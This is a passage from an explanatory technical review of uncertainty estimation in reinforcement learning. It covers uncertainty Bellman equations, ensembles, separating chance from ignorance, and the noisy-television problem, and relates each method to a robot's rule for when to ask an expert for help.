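|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2, both safe | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 10,000, of which 8,000 safe | 6.0 | 0.0064 | 0.01 |

The bound is exact when the robot thinks both outcomes are equally likely and too high otherwise, but it shrinks at the right rate as the robot gathers data. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that, under standard priors, the local uncertainty is at most a constant divided by the number of visits.

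With a neural network, the agent has no exact visit counts, so it estimates them from the network's last hidden layer. If $\phi$ is the vector of that layer's features for a state, and $\Phi$ stacks the features of all past states where the agent took the same action, then $\phi^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi$ stands in for one divided by the number of visits. It is small when the current features resemble those of past states. TD updates then train a second output of the network to estimate $u$, with $\gamma^2$ as the discount factor.

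These features leave out details that didn't matter for predicting value in training. O'Donoghue and colleagues count that as an advantage, since a change of background in a video game shouldn't look like a new situation. But if the robot trained only on dry floors, its features may not represent water, and the wet passage would count as heavily visited.

"The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration" (2018) reports tests of the method as a way to explore on 57 Atari games. It notes that the tests violate the conditions of the proof, because states recur, the policy keeps changing and the local uncertainty is only approximate. The median score rose from 79 percent of a human expert's with ordinary random exploration to 126 percent with the version that passed uncertainty back over 150 steps at a time. These scores show that the estimate can guide exploration usefully, but a query rule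 with a fixed threshold also needs the estimate to be the right size.

### Adding variances along a path

Some exploration methods estimate uncertainty at each step as a standard deviation and add these up along the path. O'Donoghue and colleagues show how this goes wrong with a choice between two actions where only the rewards are unknown. The first action gives a single random reward with variance 1. The second leads through a chain of ten states, each with an independent random reward of variance 0.1, so the total variance is also 1. Adding the standard deviations gives 1 for the first action but about 3.2 for the second, so the second wrongly appears more uncertain.

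Suppose the agent has tried each action 25 times. Its uncertainty about the single reward's average has a variance of $1/25 = 0.04$, or a standard deviation of 0.2. In the chain, its uncertainty about each average reward has a variance of $0.1/25 = 0.004$. The uncertainty Bellman equation adds the ten variances, which gives the correct total of 0.04 and the same standard deviation of 0.2. Adding the ten standard deviations instead gives $10 \cdot \sqrt{0.004} \approx 0.63$.

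The agent knows the two actions equally well, but summing standard deviations makes the chain look about three times as uncertain as the single reward. The agent would have to take the chain 250 times to bring its estimated uncertainty down to 0.2. With a query threshold of 0.5, the agent would ask for help on the chain but never on the single reward. In a simulation where the single reward was the better option, an agent using the uncertainty Bellman equation soon settled on it, while an agent using summed standard deviations took much longer.

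Adding variances is right only if the errors are independent. Suppose the ten steps are ten visits to the same cell, and the agent's uncertainty about the cell's average reward has a variance of 0.004. Any error in the agent's estimate repeats on every visit, so the errors can't cancel, and the true standard deviation of the total is 0.63. The uncertainty Bellman equation adds the ten variances and gives 0.2. This is why the proof excludes repeated states. O'Donoghue and colleagues note that any task with a fixed number of steps can meet this condition if each state is replaced by a separate copy for every step. But if the copies share an unknown reward, treating them as independent makes the supposed upper bound too low.

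### Making the bound exact

Even when its conditions hold, the uncertainty Bellman equation can overestimate uncertainty, because it does not account for errors in the values of different next states cancelling out. Suppose the robot goes to one of two rooms depending on the toss of a coin it knows to be fair. Each room has a fixed value of either 0 or 20, and the robot considers both values equally likely, independently for each room. The value before the toss is the average of the two rooms' values, so it is 0, 10 or 20 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and its variance is 50. The equation gives the average of the two rooms' variances, which is 100.

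Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, found a local term that removes the excess. Writing $V^p$ for the value of a state in a sampled environment $p$, $\bar V$ for its average over environments and $\bar p$ for the average transition probabilities, they prove that the posterior variance $U$ satisfies

$$U(s) = \gamma^2\Big(u(s) + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \bar p}\big[U(s')\big]\Big)$$

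$$u(s) = \mathrm{Var}_{\bar p}\big[\bar V(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_p\Big[\mathrm{Var}_p\big[V^p(s')\big]\Big]$$

The average of $U(s')$ covers the actions the policy may take and the states they may lead to. The first term of $u$ is the total spread in the average value of the next state, from both chance and ignorance. The second is the spread that chance alone causes in a sampled environment, averaged over the agent's beliefs. In the example, both rooms have an average value of 10, so the first term is 0. In a sampled environment, the two rooms have equal values half the time. Otherwise one is worth 0 and the other 20, so the coin produces a variance of 100. The second term is therefore 50, and with no discounting $U = -50 + 100 = 50$.

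The proof assumes that states never repeat within an episode and that transition probabilities in different states are independent. Under these conditions, the correction disappears only when the policy and all the environments the agent considers possible are deterministic, or when the agent has nothing left to learn about the values of the next states. In Luis and colleagues' numerical example, the true posterior variance is 15.7. An earlier equation, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2020 as an improvement on the 2018 bound, gives 21.3, about 36 percent too high.

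Because the local term can be negative, the estimated variance can also fall below zero if the assumptions fail. Luis and colleagues therefore usually replace negative local terms with zero. When the theory applies, this again gives an upper bound, but a closer one than before.

They compared the estimates in 2023 by giving agents a bonus for uncertain actions. One test was DeepSea, a grid in which the agent finds the only large reward by moving right at every step, although each move right brings a small penalty. Another was a set of seven connected rooms where moves work as intended 95 percent of the time. The agent using the new equation lost the least reward in both. In a pendulum task with noise and rare rewards, it was the most consistent across noise levels and did better than the agent using the 2020 bound in every setting.

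These results don't establish which estimate of uncertainty was most accurate. In the seven-room task, one agent sampled environments, solved each one and took the variance of the resulting Q-values. It explored for longer because its estimates were larger, but they may also have been more accurate, since states recur in that task. Underestimating uncertainty can help an agent that is exploring if it makes the agent stop sooner, but an agent that underestimated its uncertainty when deciding whether to ask for help would miss states where it needs help.

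The exact equation also proved hard to use with neural networks. In a longer follow-up, *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023), Luis, Bottero and colleagues report that the local terms were often around 0.001, even where separate value estimates differed greatly. A network trained on such small numbers learned little, so the researchers replaced the local term with the variance across an ensemble of Q-values and passed that back through the equation.

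This gives a usable signal but counts the same uncertainty repeatedly, since an ensemble's disagreement about a state already includes its disagreement about later ones. If the ensemble's variance is 1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the sum is about 49. The method did best in four of six simulated control tasks with rare rewards. It also helped agents that learn from recorded data. These agents need to avoid actions the data don't cover, and a query rule has to detect something similar. Over 12 such datasets, the method averaged 70.2 points, compared with 79.3 for the best earlier method, CBOP, which estimates value uncertainty differently.

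### Ensembles

Most agents approximate posterior variance by training several value estimates and measuring how much they disagree. If each member of the ensemble behaved like the solution of one environment drawn from the agent's beliefs, the variance across members would approximate the posterior variance. In practice, designers have to create the differences between members deliberately, usually in three ways:

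- Separate parameters: each member starts from different random weights. To save computation, members are often "heads", separate output layers on top of one shared network.
- Bootstrapped data: for each recorded transition, a random draw decides which members train on it, so every member learns from a slightly different sample.
- Random priors: each member's estimate is $Q_k + \lambda P_k$, where $P_k$ is a random function that never changes and the designer sets its weight $\lambda$.

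Random priors keep the members' estimates different where there are no data. Suppose that $\lambda = 1$ and three members have fixed parts of 3, −2 and −5 in a state whose reward is always 10. Training moves the learned parts to 7, 12 and 15, so all three members estimate 10. In a state the agent has never visited, the learned parts haven't been trained to cancel the fixed ones, so the members are likely to keep disagreeing. How much they disagree there depends heavily on $\lambda$, which the designer chooses.

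One reason members can agree without good evidence is that every sample of the data leaves out the same event. A robot that crosses the wet passage five times has about a one in three chance of crossing safely every time. If it does, each member learns a value of 10 whichever crossings it trains on, so a fully trained ensemble has no spread. A robot that began by treating every safety rate as equally likely would still have a posterior variance of 6.1. Random priors don't help, because the members have data for the passage and fit it perfectly.

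Rare rewards have a similar effect. Luis and colleagues found that most ensemble members may agree on values near zero until the agent finds a reward, and that adding members doesn't always help.

Shared targets also create false agreement. Suppose five members value the dry cell on the detour at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. If each member uses its own value of the dry cell to update the detour, their values for the detour become 6.2, 7.1, 8, 8.9 and 9.8, with a variance of 1.62. If all five train towards one target based on the average, 10, they all learn 8, and the variance at the junction falls to zero even though they have no new information about the dry cell. Each member therefore needs its own target if uncertainty about later states is to be reflected in the values of earlier ones.

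Heads on a shared network also can't distinguish states that the shared layers represent identically. If those layers compute the same features for a wet floor as for a dry one, each head must give the wet floor the value it learned for the dry one. Heads that agree about the dry floor will therefore agree about the wet one, and training more heads doesn't help because they all receive the same features.

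### Whether the spread converges to something meaningful

In *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration*, Flennerhag, Wang and colleagues (2020) examine whether the spread of a network's Q-values can match any consistent set of beliefs about the environment. A match requires the mean and variance at each state to agree with those at later states under the Bellman equation. They show that a network whose last layer has $n$ uncertain weights can't meet this requirement once more than $n + 1$ state–action pairs have different predictions and nonzero average TD errors. The spread is then a biased estimate of the posterior variance, whatever the agent's beliefs. The theorem doesn't determine the size or direction of the bias.

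They propose measuring the spread of TD errors instead. For one observed transition, the agent computes each ensemble member's TD error and takes the standard deviation of those errors. Every member's error uses the same reward and next state, so luck in that transition shifts all the errors equally and doesn't add to the spread. In state A, where a fair coin decides the reward, trained members all predict 10. If the reward is 20, every member's TD error is 10, so the standard deviation is zero, whereas the squared TD error is 100.

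Their second theorem shows that this measure is less biased than the spread of Q-values if, roughly, the bias is similar in successive states. If the bias is the same, its contribution to the variance is multiplied by $(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 0.0001 for a discount factor of 0.99. But real uncertainty can cancel in the same way. In the detour example with separate targets, each member's value for the detour is consistent with its own value for the dry cell, so all five have a TD error of zero at the junction. The spread of TD errors is therefore zero, although the members' values for the detour differ by up to 3.6.

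The measure also requires a completed transition, so the agent can't use it directly to choose an action or decide whether to ask for help before acting. Flennerhag and colleagues turn it into a reward for a separate set of value functions that learn to explore. In DeepSea grids with up to 50 rows, an agent trained this way was the only one they compared that performed nearly perfectly in both the deterministic and random versions. Using the spread of Q-values as the reward did worse. On seven Atari games that are hard to explore, their agent improved the average score by 30 percent. Neither theorem establishes what the spread converges to as training continues.

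The convergence question is harder than it looks, because the members learn from targets that are themselves uncertain. A typical algorithm holds a distribution over target values, uses it with the data to work out a new distribution over Q-values, copies that into the targets and repeats. It was unclear whether this process settles at all, or whether the result depends on the starting point. In 2025, van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith (2025), in *Epistemic Bellman Operators*, treated one round of this process as a single operation on distributions. It draws a set of Q-values $Q$ from the current distribution, applies the ordinary Bellman update $B$ and adds noise $\varepsilon$ for the limited data:

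$$Q_{\text{new}} = B(Q) + \varepsilon$$

They prove that each round brings any two starting distributions closer, as long as $B$ does the same for any two sets of Q-values and $\varepsilon$ is independent of $Q$. For a fixed dataset, the process therefore converges to the same distribution from any starting point. When the policy is fixed and the noise averages zero, the mean of that distribution is the ordinary solution of the Bellman equation, and there is a formula for its variances and covariances.

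The theorems don't establish that the final spread equals the posterior variance, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose the agent stays in one state forever and is uncertain only about the average reward there, with a variance of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value is ten times the average reward, so its posterior variance is 100. The repeated operation gives $1/(1 - 0.9^2) \approx 5.3$, because it adds fresh noise each round, as if the agent's error about the reward were independent at every step. An ensemble whose members keep their own data and targets would do better here, since each member's error about the reward stays the same at every step and the spread can reach 100.

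If the agent picks the action with the highest sampled value, as in Q-learning, the process still converges, but to values that are too high on average. Van der Vaart and colleagues removed this bias in a small test by choosing the action with one sample and evaluating it with another.

They also used the spread to adjust PPO, a popular training method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Their version relaxes the limit when an ensemble of value estimates agrees. Over 20 runs in each of 16 environments, it learned much better in several and not much worse in the others. In a maze of four rooms, the estimated uncertainty was high in places the policy rarely visited, as a query rule would require. These results are encouraging, but they don't test whether the uncertainty estimates are the right size. Van der Vaart and colleagues still describe uncertainty estimation in reinforcement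 learning as an open problem.

### Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice

Da Silva and colleagues built a query rule on ensemble disagreement in 2020. Their method, Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice (RCMP), is for an agent that can ask a demonstrator for actions during training, up to a fixed budget. The agent's network has several heads, each of which trains towards its own target. The uncertainty of a state is the variance across heads, averaged over the available actions $\mathcal{A}$:

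$$\mu(s) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathrm{Var}_k\big[Q_k(s,a)\big]$$

If $\mu(s)$ is above a threshold and the budget allows, the agent takes the demonstrator's action. Otherwise it explores as usual. In both cases it learns normally from the outcome and is not trained to copy the demonstrator, so it can eventually outperform them.

The first test was a grid world with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into a hole. Any move made next to a hole had a 25 percent chance of ending in it. The demonstrator followed the best policy, the agent had five heads, and the threshold was 0.11. Once the agent asked for help, the demonstrator took control until the episode ended. The agent could receive at most 700 advised steps over 1,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated the experiment 200 times.

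RCMP stopped asking after about 200 learning steps and left part of its budget unused. Agents that received advice at random moments, or through importance advising, used all 700 steps. RCMP earned more reward than the agents with random advice or no advice. According to the paper's summary, it also did better than importance advising, but in the grid world the two tied, and RCMP's advantage was that it needed less advice.

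In the Atari game Pong, the demonstrator was an agent that had trained until it won a game 21–0. The learners trained for 3 million steps, again with five heads, and the threshold was 0.1. RCMP began to outscore the agent without advice after about 1 million steps. Over the whole run it scored higher than all three alternatives, and it again used less advice than the other two advised agents. The experiment had 20 repetitions and the published curves show only 60 percent confidence intervals, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

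The tests by Da Silva and colleagues, unlike those by Singi and colleagues and by Tai and colleagues, included a comparison with random advice, so the gain doesn't come only from having a demonstrator. However, these tests measured what the agents had learned, so they don't show how well the rule would work for a deployed agent that needs help with its current decision.

The number of heads affects how steady the uncertainty estimate is. With two heads, the estimate fell during training but jumped when the agent met new situations, for example after about 120 and 200 episodes. With 100 heads, it changed smoothly.

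For a query about the current decision, averaging the variance over actions ranks states B and C in the wrong order. In state B, both actions lead to the same unknown room and each has a variance of 100, so $\mu = 100$. In state C, only one action is uncertain and the variances are 0 and 100, so $\mu = 50$. The agent should ask only in C, but any threshold between 50 and 100 makes it ask only in B, and any lower threshold makes it ask in both. If C offered nine certain actions and one uncertain one, $\mu$ would drop to 10, although the query would still be worth 5.

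In Pong, the heads estimated only the value of the state under the current policy, so they didn't compare actions. An agent in state C that plans to take the action that is certain to yield 10 would have a variance of zero, and would never learn from the demonstrator that the other action might yield 20.

### Disagreement about the best action

To put states B and C in the right order, a designer can measure how much the members of the ensemble disagree about which action is best, instead of how much they disagree about each action's value. There are at least three ways to do this:

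- Count votes: each member votes for its best action, and the agent asks if too many members vote against the majority.
- Measure the difference: the agent takes the variance across members of $Q_k(s,a_1) - Q_k(s,a_2)$ for its two best actions.
- Estimate the value of the query: the agent applies the query formula, with each member standing in for a possible environment.

The table shows what each measure gives if the ensemble represents the agent's beliefs perfectly.

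| State | Variance averaged over actions | Votes against the majority | Variance of the difference | Estimated value of the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | None (tie) | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | None (tie) | 0 | 0 |
| C | 50 | Half | 100 | 5 |
| D | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |

All three measures pick out C. None of them detects D, where every member confidently expects the wrong payoff.

Votes are easy to compute but don't measure how much the choice affects reward. If the uncertain action in C gave a reward of 9.9 or 10.1, the vote would still be split evenly, although the query would be worth only 0.05. Votes also become unreliable when the actions' estimated values are close. In state B, each member's estimates for the two actions are almost equal, so small training errors could split the vote in half and trigger a useless query.

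The variance of the difference reflects how much the values differ but not which action is better. If the uncertain action gave a reward of 20 or 40, the variance would be 100, as in C, but the agent should take that action in either case, so the query would have no value.

The estimated value of the query avoids both problems, but training errors inflate it. If each member's Q-values in state B contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, a large ensemble's estimate rises from 0 to about 0.56 with two actions, because taking each member's maximum tends to select the action it overrates. With ten actions, the estimate rises to about 1.5, which is enough to justify a query with a penalty of 1. To reduce the inflation, one could train two networks on each member's data, choose the action with one and evaluate it with the other, as van der Vaart and colleagues do with their samples.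 This would double the computation needed for training.

All three measures require complete members because they depend on how the values of different actions vary together. The uncertainty Bellman equation gives a variance for each action but no covariances. When O'Donoghue and colleagues sample Q-values from their estimate, they draw an independent normal error for each action. In state B, this treats the two actions as if they led to different rooms, and the query appears to be worth about 5.6. In state C, it appears to be worth about 4.0, so this method would rank the two states in the wrong order even if the variance for each action were exact.

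The formula that van der Vaart and colleagues derive for a fixed policy includes covariances between Q-values. They illustrate it with two actions that lead to the same state, as in state B, so their Q-values are strongly correlated. In B, the covariance is 100, so the variance of the difference between the two Q-values is $100 + 100 - 2 \cdot 100 = 0$, and the agent has no reason to ask for help.

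## Separating chance from ignorance

Return variance measures chance and posterior variance measures ignorance, but an agent usually has to estimate both from the same experience. If it mistakes chance for ignorance, it keeps asking about random outcomes whose odds it already knows. The opposite mistake may stop it from asking about things an expert could tell it.

### Splitting the variance of an ensemble

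An ensemble can estimate both if each member predicts a whole distribution of returns instead of a single Q-value. Let member $k$ predict a distribution with mean $Q_k$ and variance $V_k$. For the ensemble's overall prediction $Z$, pick a member at random and draw a return from its distribution. By the law of total variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \mathbb{E}_k[V_k] + \mathrm{Var}_k[Q_k]$$

The average spread within members estimates the aleatoric part, and the spread of their means estimates the epistemic part.

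Suppose an ensemble has two members, and both predict 0 or 20 with equal chance. Each distribution has a mean of 10 and a variance of 100, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. Suppose that in a second ensemble, one member always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 20. Neither prediction has any spread, but the means have a variance of 100, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. A return drawn from either ensemble is 0 half the time and 20 half the time, so we can't distinguish the ensembles by their total variance. A good ensemble should resemble the first in state A, where a fair coin decides the reward, and the second in state B, before the agent has seen the room.

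Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, use a version of this split for quantile networks, which they credit to Clements and colleagues (2020). If $\theta_{\tau,k}$ is member $k$'s estimate of the quantile at level $\tau$, then

$$\text{aleatoric} = \mathrm{Var}_\tau\big[\mathbb{E}_k[\theta_{\tau,k}]\big], \qquad \text{epistemic} = \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\mathrm{Var}_k[\theta_{\tau,k}]\big]$$

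The agent calculates the aleatoric part by averaging the members' estimates at each level and taking the variance of the resulting distribution. It calculates the epistemic part by taking the variance across members at each level and averaging over the levels. The two parts always add up to the same total as in the law of total variance, but the split between them can differ.

| Predictions of the two members | Total variance | Law of total variance (aleatoric + epistemic) | Quantile version (aleatoric + epistemic) |
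|---|---|---|---|
| Both: 0 or 20 with equal chance | 100 | 100 + 0 | 100 + 0 |
| One always 0, the other always 20 | 100 | 0 + 100 | 0 + 100 |
| Wet passage safe 80% of the time, or 99% | 37.6 | 34.0 + 3.6 | 18.6 + 19.0 |
| One always 10, the other 0 or 20 with equal chance | 50 | 50 + 0 | 25 + 25 |

The members' Q-values for the wet passage are 6 and 9.8, with a variance of 3.6. But between levels 0.01 and 0.2, one member's quantile is −10 and the other's is +10, a variance of 100. These levels make up 19 percent of the distribution, so the quantile version gives 19. The quantile version counts any disagreement about the shape of the distribution as ignorance, even in the last row, where both members have a Q-value of 10. The variance of the means is the better measure for a query about which action has the higher expected return. A designer can get it from the same network by averaging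 each member's quantiles before comparing members.

### Evidential methods

An evidential method estimates both parts with a single network, which outputs a distribution over possible distributions. Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024), in *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, build on a version that treats each target as a draw from a normal distribution with unknown mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For each action, the network predicts the mean and three further numbers, $n$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which determine how uncertain the mean and variance are:

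$$\text{aleatoric} = \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \mathrm{Var}[\mu] = \frac{\beta}{n(\alpha-1)}$$

The number $n$ measures the evidence behind the estimate of the mean, expressed as a number of observations, so the epistemic part is the aleatoric part divided by $n$. In state A, a well-trained network should give an aleatoric part of 100 and a very large $n$.

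$n$ is hard to learn. The network is trained to make the observed targets as likely as possible, but that likelihood depends on $\beta$ and $n$ only through $\beta(1+n)/n$. With $\alpha = 2$, the values $\beta = 100$ and $n = 1$ attribute 100 to chance and 100 to ignorance, while $\beta = 198$ and $n = 99$ attribute 198 to chance and 2 to ignorance. Both fit any set of observations equally well, so the likelihood determines only the total. The split depends on a second part of the training loss, which penalizes assigning high evidence to poor predictions. Predictions in state A miss by 10 on every toss, so this penalty can lower $n$ there and cause chance to be counted as ignorance.

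Stutts and colleagues add calibration, which adjusts the predicted percentiles so that they contain the right share of outcomes. They borrow from conformal inference, which uses held-out data to build intervals that contain the true value at a chosen rate, here 90 percent. This guarantee requires new data to resemble the calibration data. Stutts and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold in reinforcement learning, where an agent exploring unfamiliar paths soon encounters different data. In a test on an artificial curve, their uncertainty estimates rose sharply outside the network's training range, but the intervals also fell below 90 percent coverage.

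Stutts and colleagues' agent uses the epistemic estimate to choose which actions to explore. In 2024 they compared it with the earlier method of Clements and colleagues on five miniature Atari games, with 25 runs per game. Their agent reached a higher maximum score in four of the five. These scores are weak evidence that the method separates chance from ignorance, partly because Stutts and colleagues switched off "sticky actions", a setting that makes the game repeat the previous action 10 percent of the time. The random repeats interfered with calibration, but switching them off removed one source of chance that the method is supposed to recognize.

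### Four methods against four requirements

Charpentier and colleagues tested uncertainty estimates more directly in 2022. They required epistemic uncertainty to fall during training and to be higher in very different environments. They also set requirements for an agent that draws a random value for each action, from either its epistemic or its aleatoric distribution, and takes the action with the highest draw. Drawing from the epistemic distribution should make the agent learn faster in training and earn more reward when conditions change after deployment than drawing from the aleatoric one.

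They added four methods to a standard Q-learning network:

- Dropout switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the prediction changes.
- An ensemble measures the disagreement between independently trained networks.
- Deep kernel learning compares a state's features with a set of learned reference points and becomes less certain far from them.
- An evidential method called PostNet estimates how much training data lies near the state and uses this density as its amount of evidence.

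PostNet gets $n$ from a separate model of where the data lie, which avoids the problem of learning $n$ from the likelihood. It then averages the network's prediction with a vague default, weighting each by its evidence. In a state far from the training data, $n$ is close to zero, so the estimate is close to the default.

Charpentier and colleagues ran their tests on three small simulated tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a jointed arm and landing a spacecraft), with five runs each. For the unfamiliar environment, they replaced the agent's observations with random noise.

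| Requirement | Dropout | Ensemble | Deep kernel learning | PostNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty falls during training | No | No | No | Yes |
| Epistemic sampling speeds up learning | Yes | Yes | Cannot separate the two | Yes |
| Epistemic uncertainty is higher in unfamiliar environments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Epistemic sampling earns more reward in use | Yes | Yes | Cannot separate the two | Yes |

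The ensemble, the most common choice for query rules, failed both requirements that concern the size of the uncertainty. It could still guide exploration, since an agent can explore well with a poor estimate as long as its actions vary enough. As Charpentier and colleagues describe it, their ensemble had no random priors to keep its members' predictions different where there were no data, so an ensemble with priors might do better on unfamiliar states.

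PostNet's success is encouraging but limited to easy cases. Pure noise looks nothing like normal observations of a pole on a cart, so it is easier to detect than a subtle change such as a wet floor. Charpentier and colleagues also tried milder changes and found that the hardest were those that disturbed the agent's actions instead of its observations. None of the four methods offers a guarantee for these changes, because the states may still look normal. For the comparison during training, the researchers rescaled each method's uncertainty to run from 0 to 1, so this result shows whether the uncertainty fell but not whether its size was right for a fixed threshold.

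### Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay

Many agents store past transitions and learn from them repeatedly. In prioritized replay, they return most often to those with the largest TD errors. This wastes training time on the wet floor for the same reason that a query rule based on TD errors wastes questions there. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues designed Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay (UPER) to correct this by dividing the error into parts.

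They start with the average squared distance between an observed target $y$ and every quantile of every ensemble member. With $\bar Q$ for the ensemble's mean prediction, $\mathcal{E}$ for the epistemic part from the quantile version and $\mathcal{A}$ for the aleatoric part, they show that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau,k}\big[(y - \theta_{\tau,k})^2\big] = \underbrace{(y - \bar Q)^2 + \mathcal{E}}_{\mathcal{E}_\delta} + \mathcal{A}$$

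The sum $\mathcal{E}_\delta$ is their measure of ignorance. It includes the distance to the target because members can agree on a wrong value. In state D, where every member expects 10 and the agent receives −50, the disagreement is 0 but $\mathcal{E}_\delta$ is 3,600.

However, $(y-\bar Q)^2$ is a squared TD error from one transition, so it brings back the noise that the split was meant to remove. In state A, the trained members agree completely, and $\mathcal{E} = 0$. If the coin gives 20, the squared distance to the mean is 100, so $\mathcal{E}_\delta = 100$ even though the agent has nothing left to learn.

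In the version for Atari games, the target is the whole predicted distribution for the next state, so $\mathcal{E}_\delta$ also includes that distribution's spread. For example, the step from the dry corridor cell one step before the wet passage is deterministic and has a reward of −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, $\mathcal{E}_\delta$ there is 51.8, the same as the return variance, even if all the predictions are correct.

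Carrasco-Davis and colleagues report that using $\mathcal{E}_\delta$ alone as the priority did not work well in practice. They divide it by the aleatoric part instead, and derive the formula from the amount of information in a noisy measurement. Suppose an agent is uncertain about an average, with variance $\sigma^2$, and takes one measurement with noise variance $\sigma_x^2$. Its remaining variance is $\sigma^2\sigma_x^2/(\sigma^2+\sigma_x^2)$. The resulting drop in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is $\frac{1}{2}\log(1+\sigma^2/\sigma_x^2)$. Putting in the two estimates gives the priority

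$$p = \frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{\mathcal{E}_\delta}{\mathcal{A}}\right)$$

In state A this is $\frac{1}{2}\log 2 \approx 0.35$, and it would stay at 0.35 if the coin decided between 0 and 2,000. A transition with the same $\mathcal{E}_\delta$ of 100 but an aleatoric part of only 1 gets a priority of 2.3. The division therefore limits the damage from noise but does not remove the noise from the measure.

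The simplest test of UPER has five slot machines with the same average reward of 2 and standard deviations rising from 0.1 to 2.1. Prioritizing by TD error made the agent replay the noisiest machine too often and neglect the steadiest. UPER estimated the averages more accurately, almost as well as a method that knew each estimate's true error. Prioritizing the machines with the fewest updates worked better than TD error but worse than UPER, because the number of updates does not show how slowly an estimate improves when rewards are noisy.

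The other toy example is a maze with random rewards near the start and a larger, certain reward at the end. Over 300 runs, the agent using TD errors kept replaying the noisy cells, while the UPER agent concentrated on the later part of the route and learned faster.

The UPER agent, which used an ensemble of ten quantile heads, had a higher median score across 57 Atari games than four comparison agents throughout training. One of those agents differed only in using TD errors as the priority, so the gain came from the new priority and not from the larger network. UPER did much better in games such as Asterix and somewhat worse in a few, including Breakout. Each result averages only three runs. In a timing test on Pong, the ensemble trained about 12 percent slower than a single quantile network on a GPU and about 60 percent slower on a CPU.

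Like any TD error, $\mathcal{E}_\delta$ can be computed only after the agent acts, which is a drawback for a query rule. Dividing by $\mathcal{A}$ suits an agent that learns from outcomes, because it learns less from a noisy outcome. But an expert who knows the average reward can state it without the noise, so a query rule that used this priority would ask too rarely about actions with unpredictable results.

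### The noisy-television problem

In research on exploration, the noisy-television problem is a thought experiment about an agent that fails to separate chance from ignorance. The agent earns an extra reward for reaching situations it can't predict, which should lead it to new places. But if it finds a television showing static, it can stay in front of the screen indefinitely because every picture is unpredictable. An agent that asks for help whenever its predictions fail would have the same weakness.

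*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) uses a grid of 900 cells, each displaying a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In half of the grid, each cell's pattern is fixed, while in the other half the patterns change at random on every visit. An agent rewarded for prediction error moved into the random half within the first few thousand steps and stayed there. After 35,000 steps, its average error on the fixed patterns was 7.11, about the same as guessing 0.5 for every pixel, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random.

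This evidence applies less directly to TD errors. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (Griesbach and D'Eramo, 2024) uses TD errors to guide exploration and points out that noise misleads such an agent only if it affects the return. If the delivery robot passes a screen full of static on its way to the goal, the pictures change but the value of the next state doesn't, so a trained value function produces no TD error. The wet floor does affect the return, so its TD error never goes away. The same happens when the cause of a reward is hidden. Griesbach and D'Eramo had to modify the spacecraft landing task because the original places the craft above random terrain it cannot see. They concede that their method doesn't work in most random environments.

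One way to separate chance from ignorance is to measure disagreement within an ensemble of models. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) trained five models to predict the next observation and rewarded the agent where the models' predictions differed. When an outcome is unpredictable, every model eventually learns to predict the average, so the predictions agree even though each is still wrong about the next observation. Pathak and colleagues reported that their agent did not get stuck in random environments.

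In later tests, ensembles were more resistant to noise than most methods, but not immune. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) added an action to the Mountain Car task that freezes the car and shows the agent random observations. The table gives the percentage of the task's possible situations that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Source of the exploration reward | Without noise | With noise |
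|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Prediction error on features the agent can control | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Ensemble disagreement lost a third of its coverage, while prediction error on controllable features lost 86 percent. Disagreement takes time to fade, and until it does, the agent treats the noisy action as something to learn about.

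*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method that subtracts predicted noise. A network predicts the next observation and the variance of its own error, and the agent's reward is the squared error minus that variance. In the paper's own grid worlds with a noisy television, this agent explored widely, while an agent rewarded for plain prediction error did not. However, it covered Mountain Car poorly even without noise, which suggests that the method depends heavily on the task and the settings.

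Learning-progress methods reward improvement instead of error. Hou and colleagues train a second network to predict how large the error was before the latest update. The agent's reward is the difference between this prediction and its current error, both on a logarithmic scale. An update doesn't change the error on random static, so the reward there is zero. They prove that, if observations contain normally distributed noise of constant size, the ideal form of this reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing from the data. In Mountain Car, adding noise reduced their agent's coverage the least, but its lead over the ensemble with noise was smaller than the variation between its own runs. It also visited the most states in both noisy versions of a three-room maze and had the best score in four of six Atari tests, which covered each game with and without added noise.

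Bhaskara and Wang compare the current error with an estimate of the error that will remain after training. A second network, the critic, learns this noise floor from the errors that remain after each update. Its estimate for the random half of the grid came within 5 percent of the true value after 400 steps, long before the main model had learned the fixed patterns. The agent spent 71 percent of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half and reached an error of 1.86, compared with 1.74 when it was given the true noise floor. Rewarding only the improvement from a single update did worse than moving at random, because one noisy sample is a poor estimate of the floor. The study did not include an ensemble.

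A query rule can use learning progress to decide whether more practice would help, but not whether an expert would. An agent that has stopped improving may have learned everything, or it may be facing a problem too hard for it, in which case an expert could be very useful.

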